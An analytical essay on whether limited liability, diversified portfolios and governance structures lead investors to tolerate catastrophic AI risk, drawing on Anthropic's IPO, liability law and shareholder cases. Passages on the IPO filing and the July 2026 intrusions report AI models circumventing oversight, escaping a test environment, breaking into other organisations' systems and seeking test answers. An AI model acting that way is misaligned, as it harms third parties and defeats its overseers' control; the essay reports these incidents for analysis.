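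Amazon and Google can also lose money on Anthropic in other ways. According to Rijo, Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services, and Google would lose some of those sales if Anthropic failed. Amazon has promised Anthropic a credit facility that opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Amazon's quarterly report, cited in capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Fortune (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record profit in one quarter to Anthropic, so a collapse would hurt Amazon's shareholders too. These potential losses give both companies a reason to want Anthropic to avoid disasters. But the losses depend on the size of the companies' contracts with Anthropic and their stakes in it, so they do not grow with the harm to outsiders.

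### When a court can charge an owner

American courts already make some owners pay more than they invested. The most direct way is to "pierce the veil", which means holding owners liable for the company's debts. This usually requires proof that the owners treated the company as an extension of themselves and that keeping the two legally separate would allow a fraud or a similar injustice. Owners are at risk if they pay personal bills from the company's account, keep no separate records and empty the company when a lawsuit arrives. A 1991 study by the law professor Robert Thompson found that courts had pierced the veil in about 40 percent of roughly 1,600 American cases, but never to hold the shareholders of a publicly traded company liable. The 40 percent figure is a poor guide to a typical owner's odds, because most disputes never produce a reported decision.

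An owner can also be liable for its own part in the harm. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court considered whether a parent company had to help pay for cleaning up pollution at a subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. It held that the parent would be directly liable only if it had managed or directed the plant's pollution-related operations, and that owning and controlling the subsidiary was not enough. The Court also presumed that people who held posts at both companies were acting for the subsidiary when they ran its plant. But an environmental manager who worked only for the parent had played a prominent part in handling the pollution, so the Court sent the case back for a closer look at his role. Economists later used the ruling to study how a parent's exposure to liability affects pollution.

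*Bestfoods* interpreted a federal pollution law, but state courts have applied similar reasoning to accidents. After a refinery fire killed two workers, the Illinois Supreme Court held in *Forsythe v. Clark USA* (2007) that a parent company could be liable if it gave specific directions that imposed a budget strategy on its subsidiary, disregarded the subsidiary's interests, and foreseeably led to injuries. By analogy, an investor who ordered an AI company to cancel a safety test to meet a release date might be liable. An investor who only voted for a director or asked about revenue almost certainly would not be.

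A bankruptcy trustee can also often recover money that a company paid its shareholders while it was insolvent, or that left it with too little capital to operate. The trustee can usually look back two years under federal law and about four under most state laws. This rule rarely helps against tail risk, a small chance of a very large loss. Courts tend to discount a possible liability by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of owing $5 trillion would count as a $5 billion debt. A company worth $1.75 trillion would look solvent until the disaster, and its earlier dividends and share buybacks would normally be lawful. The rule also does not apply to an early investor who sold shares on the stock market, because the money came from another investor, not the company.

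A cloud company can be liable without owning any shares if its own conduct contributed to the harm. It might supply a faulty component, ignore a customer's misuse that it knew about, or sell access to a dangerous model. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed a wrongful-death suit to proceed against both Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company that had used Google's technology and cloud services. The claims against Google concerned what it had allegedly supplied and known. The parties agreed to settle in early 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. If a court found a cloud company liable for its own conduct, victims could collect from all of its assets, regardless of the size of its stake in the AI company.

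Venture funds with minority stakes are unlikely to face any of these claims. They normally keep their money separate from the company's, and they do not run its safety tests or decide how it deploys its models. A fund with a board seat has more influence, but the director it appoints is supposed to act for the company. A court would need evidence that the fund itself had directed the harmful conduct. Strategic investors can have even less control. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares that carry almost no votes, and these shares generally gain votes only when transferred to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). That makes it harder to argue that either company controls Anthropic through its shares.

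Anthropic's co-founders do have control, but holding them liable would raise less than the roughly $140 billion their combined stakes were worth at the offer price, because their Anthropic shares would become worthless if the company collapsed. Victims could pursue a venture fund's stakes in other companies, but most of the fund's money comes from pension schemes, endowments and other outside investors, who are usually limited partners. Even if a court held the fund itself liable, those investors would generally owe no more than they had agreed to put in.

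## Does a diversified portfolio make investors more or less tolerant of catastrophe?

Many investors in frontier AI are diversified, so they can more easily bear the ruin of any one company. But some of them also own shares in many of the companies that a large AI disaster would damage.

### When one company's ruin hardly matters

Suppose a company can take a gamble that raises its value by 3 percent if it works and destroys the company if it fails. The founder has 90 percent of her wealth in the shares and, like many people, would find losing half her wealth about as bad as doubling it would be good. She should therefore accept the gamble only if the chance of ruin is below about 1.1 percent. A fund with the same attitude to risk, but only 1 percent of its money in the company, should accept a chance of up to 2.9 percent. The gamble stops raising the company's value on average at roughly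 the same point, so the fund is almost risk-neutral, meaning that its decision depends almost entirely on the average result.

Simkovic argues that limited liability and diversification together push investors towards this attitude. He imagines a cautious investor with small stakes in thousands of nuclear plants, each owned by a separate company and each with an independent chance of disaster. The investor should want all the plants to skimp on maintenance, because every plant would save money and a disaster at one would cost the investor only a small stake. Without limited liability, the victims of a disaster could pursue the investor's other assets, and spreading money across thousands of plants would look much less safe.

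Managers cannot spread their careers across many companies, so they tend to be more cautious than their shareholders. American corporate governance is meant to correct this, as Armour and Gordon explain in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* (2014). Companies pay executives partly in shares and options, and courts rarely hold directors liable when a risk taken in good faith turns out badly. Share prices also push managers to take risks, because most of the investors who set them are diversified and do not mind risks specific to one company. Encouraging risk is sensible when only those who chose to invest can lose. Drug companies, for example, have to try treatments that are likely to fail in order to find ones that work.

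Venture funds have a further reason to like risk. Broughman and Wansley point out in *Risk-Seeking Governance* (2023) that most of a venture fund's gains come from one or two companies that grow enormously. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of 20 start-ups. If they all grow steadily and double in value, the fund ends up with $400 million. If each instead takes a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a fortyfold return and a 90 percent chance of total loss, the fund ends up with $800 million on average. One success would match the steady plan, and there is an 88 percent chance of at least one. But each founder has a 90 percent chance of ending up with nothing.

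According to Broughman and Wansley, venture funds therefore have to persuade founders to take risks they would otherwise avoid. In exchange, the funds offer them a chance to sell some shares early, job security when the company struggles and a soft landing if it fails. Broughman and Wansley add that outsiders to this bargain bear some of the risk without being paid for it.

This theory fits a young AI company better than one the size of Anthropic, where outside investors no longer elect any directors. A successful investment can also leave a venture fund undiversified. If its stake in an AI company has grown to several times the value of everything else it owns, the fund would lose most of its value if that company were ruined, although the pension schemes and endowments that invest in the fund may still be well diversified.

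### When the portfolio includes the victims

A universal owner is an investor, such as a large pension or index fund, that holds a slice of nearly the whole market. Suppose such a fund owns 1 percent of an AI company worth $1.5 trillion and 1 percent of every other listed company. If a disaster destroys the AI company and does $10 trillion of harm to others, including $4 trillion to the other listed companies, the fund loses $15 billion on the AI company and $40 billion on the rest of its portfolio. A venture fund with the same AI stake and no shares in the damaged companies loses only the $15 billion.

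Suppose the AI company could add $30 billion to its value by releasing a model early, but doing so would slightly raise the chance of this disaster. The table shows how much the chance could rise before the release stopped being worthwhile on average, assuming that victims collect little from the ruined company and that only its shareholders benefit from the early release.

| | Venture fund | Universal owner | Society |
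|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the AI company | $15 billion | $15 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Loss on other listed companies | None | $40 billion | $4 trillion |
| Harm to people and unlisted property | None | None | $6 trillion |
| Gain from early release | $300 million | $300 million | $30 billion |
| Highest acceptable extra chance of disaster | 2% | 0.55% | 0.26% |

The universal owner is much more cautious than the venture fund but would still accept about twice as much extra risk as society should. Neither fund has a financial reason to count the $6 trillion of harm to people and unlisted property.

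Armour and Gordon describe the same conflict at a bank. The bank's shares are worth $1 million, half of them owned by its manager and half by diversified investors, who also own $100 million of shares in other companies. A risky strategy has a 90 percent chance of earning $333,000 and a 10 percent chance of destroying the bank, in which case all other share prices fall by 10 percent. On average, the manager and the diversified investors each gain $100,000 on their bank shares, but the diversified investors lose $1 million on their other shares.

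The diversified investors would not protect the rest of their portfolio by selling their shares in the bank and pushing down its price. They would still lose $1 million on average, and would also give up the $100,000 gain. Armour and Gordon therefore expect the bank's share price to rise when it adopts the strategy, even though most of its owners would be better off if it did not. Similarly, an AI company's share price reflects the profits its shareholders expect from it, but not the damage it might do to other companies they own. A universal owner can reduce that damage only by influencing the company's behaviour or supporting regulation.

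Several law professors have urged diversified investors to use their influence. In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), Madison Condon estimated what BlackRock, the largest asset manager, would gain by making ExxonMobil and Chevron cut their carbon emissions by 40 percent. Kahan and Rock summarise the calculation in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs* (2023). If the cuts reduced both companies' share prices by 20 percent, BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on its stakes but avoid $9.7 billion in climate damage to its other holdings, a net gain of $3.4 billion.

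Gordon's *Systematic Stewardship* (2022) gave the idea a basis in investment theory. Index funds have already diversified away idiosyncratic risk, so they gain little from trying to improve individual companies. Gordon argues that they should instead use their votes to reduce systematic risk, for example by backing a large bank's managers against an activist investor who wants them to take more risk. On this view, a pension fund that presses for caution is protecting its members' savings and doesn't need to sacrifice returns for social goals.

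Frontier AI companies are plausible candidates for the same treatment, but they differ from banks in some respects. Armour and Gordon note that a bank's collapse causes the wider damage, whereas at most other companies the damage comes first and the resulting lawsuits cause the collapse. Liability can therefore do more to deter an oil company or a nuclear operator than a bank. But tort law mainly covers injuries and physical damage, and victims usually cannot recover purely financial losses. Armour and Gordon cite faulty software as a product outside finance that could cause such losses. If an AI failure stopped payments or shut down businesses without injuring anyone or damaging property, universal owners could suffer large losses that the developer would probably not have to cover.

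### Harm and benefits that the portfolio leaves out

Even the broadest stock portfolio covers only part of the economy. Restaurants, law firms and homes mostly belong to private owners. Kahan and Rock point out that a universal owner has no stake in people's health, and that companies can pass some of their losses on to customers through higher prices. Large funds also hold more shares in rich countries. Tallarita (2023), in *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy*, found that India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America provide only 8 percent of the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds, though they have 52 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its output.

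Investors may also care too little about the distant future. Tallarita considers how much a fund that owns 1 percent of the world economy would pay in 2023 for $1 trillion of benefits to the market in 2150. If the fund discounted the future by 2 percent a year, it would pay $809 million. At 7 percent, which is closer to what stock investors expect to earn, it would pay only $2 million. This objection is serious for climate change but weaker for AI, where the feared disasters could come much sooner. For a disaster ten years away, raising the discount rate from 2 to 7 percent would reduce what the fund would pay by about 38 percent.

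A larger difficulty is that AI may benefit the rest of the portfolio. Suppose the early release in the table also raised the value of other listed companies by $100 billion, because they could replace staff or design products faster. The universal owner would then gain $1.3 billion and accept up to a 2.4 percent extra chance of disaster, more than the venture fund would. Some of that $100 billion might come from lower wages, which would benefit shareholders at workers' expense. A universal owner is therefore reliably more cautious than a venture fund only if the danger to its other holdings outweighs what they stand to gain from AI.

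### Would fund managers act on it?

Much of the invested money belongs to savers, but asset managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard cast many of the shareholder votes. The managers earn a small fee on the assets, which Simkovic says can be as low as 0.03 percent a year for an index fund covering the whole market. At that rate, a $55 billion loss to the fund would cost its manager only $16.5 million a year, so the manager would gain much less than the savers from preventing it.

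A manager also runs many funds whose interests differ. Tallarita estimated that many of the index funds with the largest holdings in ExxonMobil would lose money from a climate measure that helped the stock market as a whole. Similarly, if a manager persuaded AI developers to slow down, investors in its whole-market fund might gain while investors in its technology fund lost, and the manager owes a legal duty to both.

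Kahan and Rock think competition is an even bigger obstacle. In Condon's example, other oil producers could replace what ExxonMobil and Chevron stopped selling. BlackRock would lose money if the replacement production cancelled more than about 35 percent of the benefit, and Kahan and Rock cite an estimate of around 50 percent for cuts in American fossil-fuel production. Likewise, if a universal owner persuaded one AI company to delay a model, a Chinese or privately owned developer might take that company's customers. Measures that do not help rivals take customers are easier to justify. For example, better protection against the theft of a model costs money but need not delay its release.

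Investors have limited legal means to make a company protect their other investments. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a shareholder argued that Meta's directors should consider the harm the company did to its diversified shareholders' other investments. A Delaware court ruled that they had no duty to do so. In *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Gordon accepts that result but says directors may still take those investments into account. This narrows his earlier disagreement with Kahan and Rock, who had argued that corporate law's focus on the single company would expose cooperating investors to lawsuits. Gordon's reply, also titled *Systematic Stewardship* (2023), called the obstacles practical ones. The ruling supports Kahan and Rock's view of what directors owe shareholders, but a board may still choose to be cautious.

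The judge also suggested that a company could adopt a broader duty by becoming a public benefit corporation, as Rissman recounts in *When Fiduciaries Collide* (2026). Few shareholders have wanted this. Most of the 15 proposals for such a conversion in 2021 received only 2 or 3 percent of the vote. Anthropic and OpenAI are already public benefit corporations, but their investors did not force them to become so.

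American politics has made fund managers more wary. States such as Florida and Texas restrict how investors may consider environmental and social issues, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Legal Limits of ESG in Fiduciary Decision-Making* (2026) reports that such laws typically let investors consider only financial factors. A universal owner's concern about its own losses should count as a financial factor. However, Rissman describes a model bill from a conservative legislative group that would bar pension managers from treating risks as material if they are "systemic, general, or not investment-specific."

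Even a determined fund manager may have too few votes to change what a company does. Tallarita studied 253 coal, oil and gas companies in a global share index and found that insiders owned more than 5 percent of the company at two-thirds of them. Insiders have even more control at the frontier AI companies, where founders, a trust or a nonprofit usually decide who sits on the board. Universal-owner theory may therefore be right about what diversified investors should want but of little use in predicting what the companies will do.

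### Owning rival developers

An investor who owns shares in several AI developers gains less when one takes business from another, and so has less reason to hurry a release. Suppose $25 billion of the $30 billion gain from the early release came from rivals that the universal owner also held. The owner would make only $50 million overall, and the largest extra chance of disaster it would accept would fall from 0.55 to 0.09 percent. For a venture fund that owned 1 percent of every rival, that limit would fall from 2 to 0.33 percent.

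Economists have looked for this kind of restraint in other industries, mostly out of concern that it hurts customers. Kahan and Rock cite a 2018 study suggesting that overlapping ownership may have raised American air fares, and later work that attributes the result to owners who were less diversified than universal owners. We can't tell from this evidence whether common owners would restrain AI developers. An investor who asked several developers to slow down together could also be accused of organising a cartel. Some American politicians have already made that accusation about investors' climate campaigns.

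But an investor can also back several developers because it doesn't know which will win. Suppose five are competing for a market that only one will capture. An investor who backs one at random has an 80 percent chance of losing the money, while an investor who backs all five is certain to own part of the winner. That certainty makes it easier to finance all five, including some that might otherwise run out of money. Microsoft and Google each already finance more than one developer.

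Investors can help finance a race with money alone, but to slow it down they would need influence over several companies at once. Anthropic's largest outside owners have almost no votes, so overlapping ownership seems more likely to add competitors than to restrain them. The hyperscalers could still restrain them to some extent through their supply contracts, if they wanted to.

### If nobody survives

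Human extinction differs from every disaster considered so far because nobody would be left to sue, pay damages or collect on an investment. Limited liability would make no difference, since it cannot protect an investor's life.

In principle, this gives ordinary shareholders a strong reason to oppose the risk. Suppose an early release would add a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction and raise the developer's share price by 2 percent. A saver who owns $2,000 of the shares through an index fund would gain $40. If she would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, she should want the company to wait. A founder with $20 billion of shares would gain $400 million, and might favour the release unless he would pay more than that to avoid the same risk. Both calculations leave out the deaths of everyone else, including the shareholders' own children.

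But the saver can do almost nothing about it. If she sells her shares, someone else will buy them, and the company will carry on as before. She gives up the $40 and remains exposed to almost the same risk. Even if millions of savers preferred the company to wait, each would have little reason to act alone.

A diversified investor also cannot protect herself from extinction by choosing different investments. Extinction would make government bonds and farmland as worthless to her as AI shares, so fear of it gives her no financial reason to prefer a cautious company's shares. Making shareholders liable for damages could reduce the risk of extinction only if the resulting precautions against disasters that leave survivors also made extinction less likely.

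### What interest rates imply

Fear of extinction could still affect financial markets by changing how much people save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that this fear should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who think they may not live to enjoy their savings have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more interest. Rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them much richer, because they will want to spend some of their future income now.

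A standard textbook formula combines these effects:

r = ρ + m + θ·g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, m is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable as people grow richer. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no chance of extinction, the real rate is 3 percent. A 3 percent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 6 percent. With expected growth of 10 percent a year and no chance of extinction, it would be 11 percent.

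Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or financial markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. A later paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), suggests that rates could rise substantially well before the technology arrives. If people expect their wealth to determine their share of an AI-driven economy, they compete to accumulate wealth in advance. In the model's main scenarios, this competition raises one-year interest rates from about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent.

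Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". The formula treats growth as having more of what people already buy. If AI instead brought new things worth saving for, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more and push rates down. The extinction part of the argument is also open to doubt, because someone who expects a disaster may still save, knowing the money will matter only if they survive. Many other things also affect interest rates, including government borrowing and the current heavy investment in data centres.

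Higher rates would also be hard to interpret, since either a boom or a growing fear of extinction could cause them. The low rates that Chow and colleagues observed in 2023 or earlier are somewhat more informative, because they suggest that most investors at the time expected neither, but they are weak evidence of what investors believe now. Investors may also have been willing to finance dangerous technology because they thought a catastrophe too unlikely to worry about. If so, making them liable for one would have changed their decisions very little.

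## How have investors in AI companies responded to catastrophic risk so far?

Investors have put record sums into AI companies that warn of catastrophe, and few seem to have examined the danger closely before investing. Limited liability could explain this, but investors may also think that a disaster is very unlikely, that courts would never make the company pay for it, or that careful companies earn more.

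### Buying shares despite the warnings

Investors ordered nearly $500 billion of Anthropic's shares when $81 billion was for sale, according to Ehsan (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*. Anthropic had warned them in its IPO filing that AI could try to manipulate people, that models are getting better at circumventing oversight, and that their abilities may improve faster than Anthropic can develop safeguards, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks to humanity*. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model discovered a password, used it to gain administrator access, and then reached someone's personal information.

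The $500 billion figure exaggerates the demand. *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth* (Kedrosky, 2026) explains that orders are not binding and that large investors routinely ask for more than they want because they expect to receive a fraction of what they request. Kedrosky, for example, once bid for all of Facebook's offering.

The $93.5 billion that buyers paid is better evidence, but it shows only that they thought the shares were worth $83 each. The risk of a catastrophe may already have lowered that price. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year from a company whose profits will grow by 6 percent a year indefinitely. Under a standard formula, they should pay 25 times next year's profit. If they also see a 1 percent chance each year of a disaster that wipes the company out, they should pay about 20 times. The company could still sell all the shares it offered, but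 at a price about a fifth lower.

The length of the warnings is not very informative either. American law requires companies to disclose risks, and shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important one, so investors are used to long lists of things that probably won't happen. Anthropic gave 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, while SpaceX gave 38 of more than 250, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors at Anthropic and 15,600 at Meta. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words, and hardly anyone fears that quantum computers will end humanity.

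Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing treats dangers as possible costs to Anthropic and does not count the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. An investor valuing the shares needs to know about that harm only where the company might have to pay for it.

At least one professional analyst approaches the risk in the same way. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes of the research firm PitchBook calls rogue AI a real investment risk that could bring lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs and a loss of customers' trust. All of these are losses to the company. When asked what would justify a $2 trillion valuation, Rolfes mentions lasting revenue, wider profit margins, loyal customers and spare cash, but does not mention safety.

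### A training delay and a rising share price

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model follows people's intentions and values). Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. They closed 15.9 percent higher, which suggests that investors did not care only about speed.

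However, other AI companies' shares were also recovering from a sell-off that day. Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026) notes that Anthropic had fallen below its $83 offer price the week before, which may have attracted bargain hunters. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption, and Reuters then reported that the company had found weaknesses in codes designed to resist quantum computers. Investors could have taken that as a sign of how capable its unreleased models were. Cybersecurity shares jumped too, with Cloudflare up 11.9 percent, according to 정 (2026), *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a Korean market report. Alphabet, which competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, gained 7.4 percent. It could have benefited whether the delay hurt or helped Anthropic.

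When Amodei announced the delay, he also called for rules that would slow rivals, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a much more powerful model to build the next one. Investors may have liked the prospect of a slower race more than the delay itself.

Anthropic's shares had already made large moves for other reasons. The table uses figures from Stan (2026), *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*; Dina (2026), *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*; EconoTimes (2026), *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday*; and AP (2026), *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks*.

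| Trading day | Anthropic's shares | Wider market |
|---|---|---|
| November 19 (first day) | Closed 17% above the offer price | US indexes at seven-month lows |
| November 20 | Fell more than 10% | AI sell-off |
| November 27 | Rose 11.0% | Nasdaq up 2.3% |
| November 30 (delay announced) | Rose 15.9% | Nasdaq up 1.4% |

Economists normally handle this problem with an event study. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, subtract that from its movement on the day of the news, and check whether the remainder is unusually large. Anthropic's shares had traded on only six days before the announcement, too few for a reliable estimate.

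The direct cost of the delay was probably too small to detect. If it pushed all of Anthropic's future profits back by six weeks, and investors discounted those profits by 10 percent a year, the shares should have lost about 1.2 percent of their value. Detecting a loss that small would take roughly 280 similar announcements with ordinary daily swings of around 10 percent, or 25 if the swings shrank to 3 percent. The loss could be larger if customers moved to a rival during the delay. Still, the episode is some evidence against the view that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

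### The intrusions of July 2026

In mid-July, two OpenAI models escaped from a restricted test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the test. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations' systems during testing.

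These incidents did little damage but made a larger accident easier to imagine, so the market's reaction might have shown whether investors were worried. OpenAI had no public share price, though, and the shares of its listed backers are a very insensitive substitute. Suppose OpenAI was worth $800 billion and the news cut that by 5 percent. Microsoft's 27 percent stake would have lost about $11 billion, less than 0.4 percent of the value of a $3 trillion company. Microsoft's shares often move more than that in a day for no obvious reason. The details also emerged gradually, around the time in late July when Microsoft usually reports its annual results. Its share price is therefore almost no evidence of how investors saw the intrusions.

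Despite Anthropic's intrusions, investors valued the company far more highly at its listing in November than in its last private funding round. But its sales were growing so quickly that a modest discount for the added danger would not have been noticeable.

### What investors ask before and after they invest

Angelo Calvello, a trustee of a police pension fund, wrote in Institutional Investor after the July intrusions that few pension funds and other asset owners appeared to ask about danger before they invest. They ask about bias, privacy and job losses, for which the industry has standard frameworks, but they rarely ask whether a model might act in ways its developers did not intend.

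Calvello suggests that investors ask who outside the company can check its controls, how quickly a fund would learn that one had failed, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a release. Pension funds that invest through venture funds have a harder time finding out, because they learn only what the venture fund's managers choose to tell them. According to Calvello, almost nobody asks those managers whether they looked into safety before investing.

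This is one trustee's impression, not a survey. Some investors may ask in private, and the largest have access to executives that a police pension fund lacks. But if Calvello is broadly right, that counts against the idea that investors see safety as a source of profit, because investors who did would examine a company's safety testing as carefully as its profit margins.

Shareholders in listed companies can also put resolutions to a vote. At Microsoft, a resolution asking for a report on misinformation created by AI received 21 percent of votes in December 2023, and one asking for a report on how the company obtained its training data received 36 percent a year later. These are substantial minorities, but neither resolution was about catastrophe. A shareholder could have voted for the second out of concern about copyright lawsuits alone.

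Results at Alphabet and Meta are harder to interpret because their founders hold so many votes. Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so a resolution that every other shareholder supported would get only about 39 percent. Amazon has no class of shares with extra votes, so its results better reflect what outside investors want. But since November 2025, staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission have stopped reviewing most companies' reasons for leaving resolutions off the ballot. The resolutions that reached a vote in 2026 may therefore be a poor sample of those that shareholders wanted to put to a vote.

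### Fighting liability laws

Some investors have spent heavily to influence the law. In 2024, the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and allowed the state's attorney general to sue those that did not. The governor vetoed it. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and favours a single national policy on AI over separate state laws.

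These investors could believe that limited liability protects them and still have reason to spend so much to defeat the law. The law could cost them only what they had invested, but that may be worth a great deal. In the earlier worked example, safety spending and expected damages under the law cost the shareholders $6.6 billion. If a disaster would cost them nothing without the law, they would gain $6.6 billion by defeating it. A $100 million campaign would then be worthwhile if it reduced the law's chance of passing by about 1.5 percentage points.

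Investors' lobbying shows that they expect a law to cost them something, but not that they expect to pay for a catastrophe in full, or even that they think one is likely. SB 1047 would have imposed testing and paperwork even on developers that never had an accident, and its opponents said it would discourage companies from releasing models for others to modify. Leading the Future's aims go well beyond liability, so we can't infer from its budget how much investors would pay to avoid being sued.

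Owners also disagree with one another. Elon Musk, who had put a large sum into xAI, publicly supported SB 1047. But he was in a bitter dispute with OpenAI, which opposed the bill, so his support may have had little to do with how much xAI stood to lose.

### When guardians overrule investors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given power to people who are supposed to put the public before profit. The law professor Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter call such people mission guardians. In a paper discussed in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, they argue that guardians can harm both investors and the mission.

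They call this danger "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Boycotts followed, seven American states sold pension holdings worth almost $1 billion in total, and Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. Unilever then gave the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel, against the directors' wishes.

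Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Its nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. The directors who had been most concerned about safety lost their seats, and several prominent safety researchers later left.

The Ben & Jerry's case is fairly weak evidence about investors. In the week of the announcement, Unilever also warned that rising costs would reduce its margins, and six months later its shares fell sharply after news of an unpopular takeover bid. The OpenAI case is more relevant, because it shows that financial pressure can make a board reverse a decision even when investors have no power to elect that board. Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal, but it could offer jobs to everyone who wanted to leave.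 Many employees also owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving.

In June 2026, Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement because a large enough majority of its investors could abolish the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which should discourage the trustees from going too far. Mowshowitz's reading is that this power has belonged mainly to the founders and employees since the listing. If he is right, the people who can restrain the trustees are now less diversified than the public shareholders.

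### Capping profits

OpenAI once capped its investors' returns, starting at 100 times the investment for its earliest backers, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. It hoped that investors with less to gain would be less inclined to put profit before safety. It dropped the caps in its 2025 restructuring.

The legal scholar Gad Weiss doubts that the profit caps would have worked. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, he imagines a start-up worth $100 million with two equal owners, Romeo, whose profits are capped, and Juliette, whose profits are not. The managers propose a safety feature that is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120 million, by preventing lawsuits, or lower it to $90 million, by costing more than it saves. Juliette supports it because her half would gain $2.5 million on average. If Romeo's cap is $50 million, he opposes it because he would get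 none of the possible gain but bear half of the possible loss.

But skipping safety work can be a gamble too. Suppose the managers instead propose a hasty release with a 90 percent chance of raising the company's value to $120 million and a 10 percent chance of destroying the company. The table shows how both proposals affect Romeo on average.

| Romeo's cap | Weiss's safety feature | Hasty release |
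|---|---|---|
| $5 million | No change | Loses $0.5 million |
| $50 million | Loses $2.5 million | Loses $5 million |
| $500 million | Gains $2.5 million | Gains $4 million |

A cap of $5 million gives Romeo a reason to oppose the hasty release but not the safety feature. Weiss is right that a cap can backfire, but a low cap would still discourage the kind of gamble that limited liability encourages. However, few people would invest on those terms.

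Weiss's other objection, that many investors in AI companies are not mainly seeking financial returns, is harder to answer. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7 percent of the money invested in generative AI start-ups in 2023. In a survey of 79 corporate venture funds, only 11 percent put financial returns ahead of strategic aims such as early access to technology or new customers for the parent company. A cap on returns does little to restrain a cloud company that mainly wants to sell computing power. A proposal to make shareholders liable would also do little to restrain it, unless the possible damages were large compared with what it earns from its relationship with the AI company.

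### Four explanations

Investors' behaviour so far fits four different explanations, which can be true at the same time:

| Explanation | Evidence for it so far | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Their losses stop at what they invested | They finance companies that could do far more harm than they could pay for | Whether owners become more cautious when they have more to lose |
| They think a catastrophe is very unlikely | Few seem to ask about it | Whether they start asking after a serious accident |
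| They expect courts never to impose the liability | The law on harm caused by AI is unsettled | Whether share prices fall after a ruling or law that makes developers liable |
| They think safety raises profits | Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the delay | Whether prices rise after many similar announcements |

The idea that investors think safety raises profits has the weakest support. The evidence for it is mainly one noisy day of trading, and Calvello's account of what investors ask is evidence against it. Anthropic warned buyers that extra safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes.

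Investors have some reason to expect courts to be lenient. Porcaro wants courts to apply strict liability to advanced AI, as they do to blasting with dynamite. He concedes that courts have traditionally reserved it for activities that threaten physical harm, so it might not cover stolen data or financial losses. But even an investor certain that Anthropic would never pay damages should worry about a disaster, because it could destroy the expected profits that make up most of the company's value.

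Limited liability has a similar problem as an explanation. It explains why investors might ignore the difference between a $5 trillion disaster and a $50 trillion one, but either could cost them their whole investment. Investors who thought such a disaster reasonably likely should still ask how the company planned to prevent it. The simplest reason for not asking is that they think it very unlikely or have never seriously considered it.

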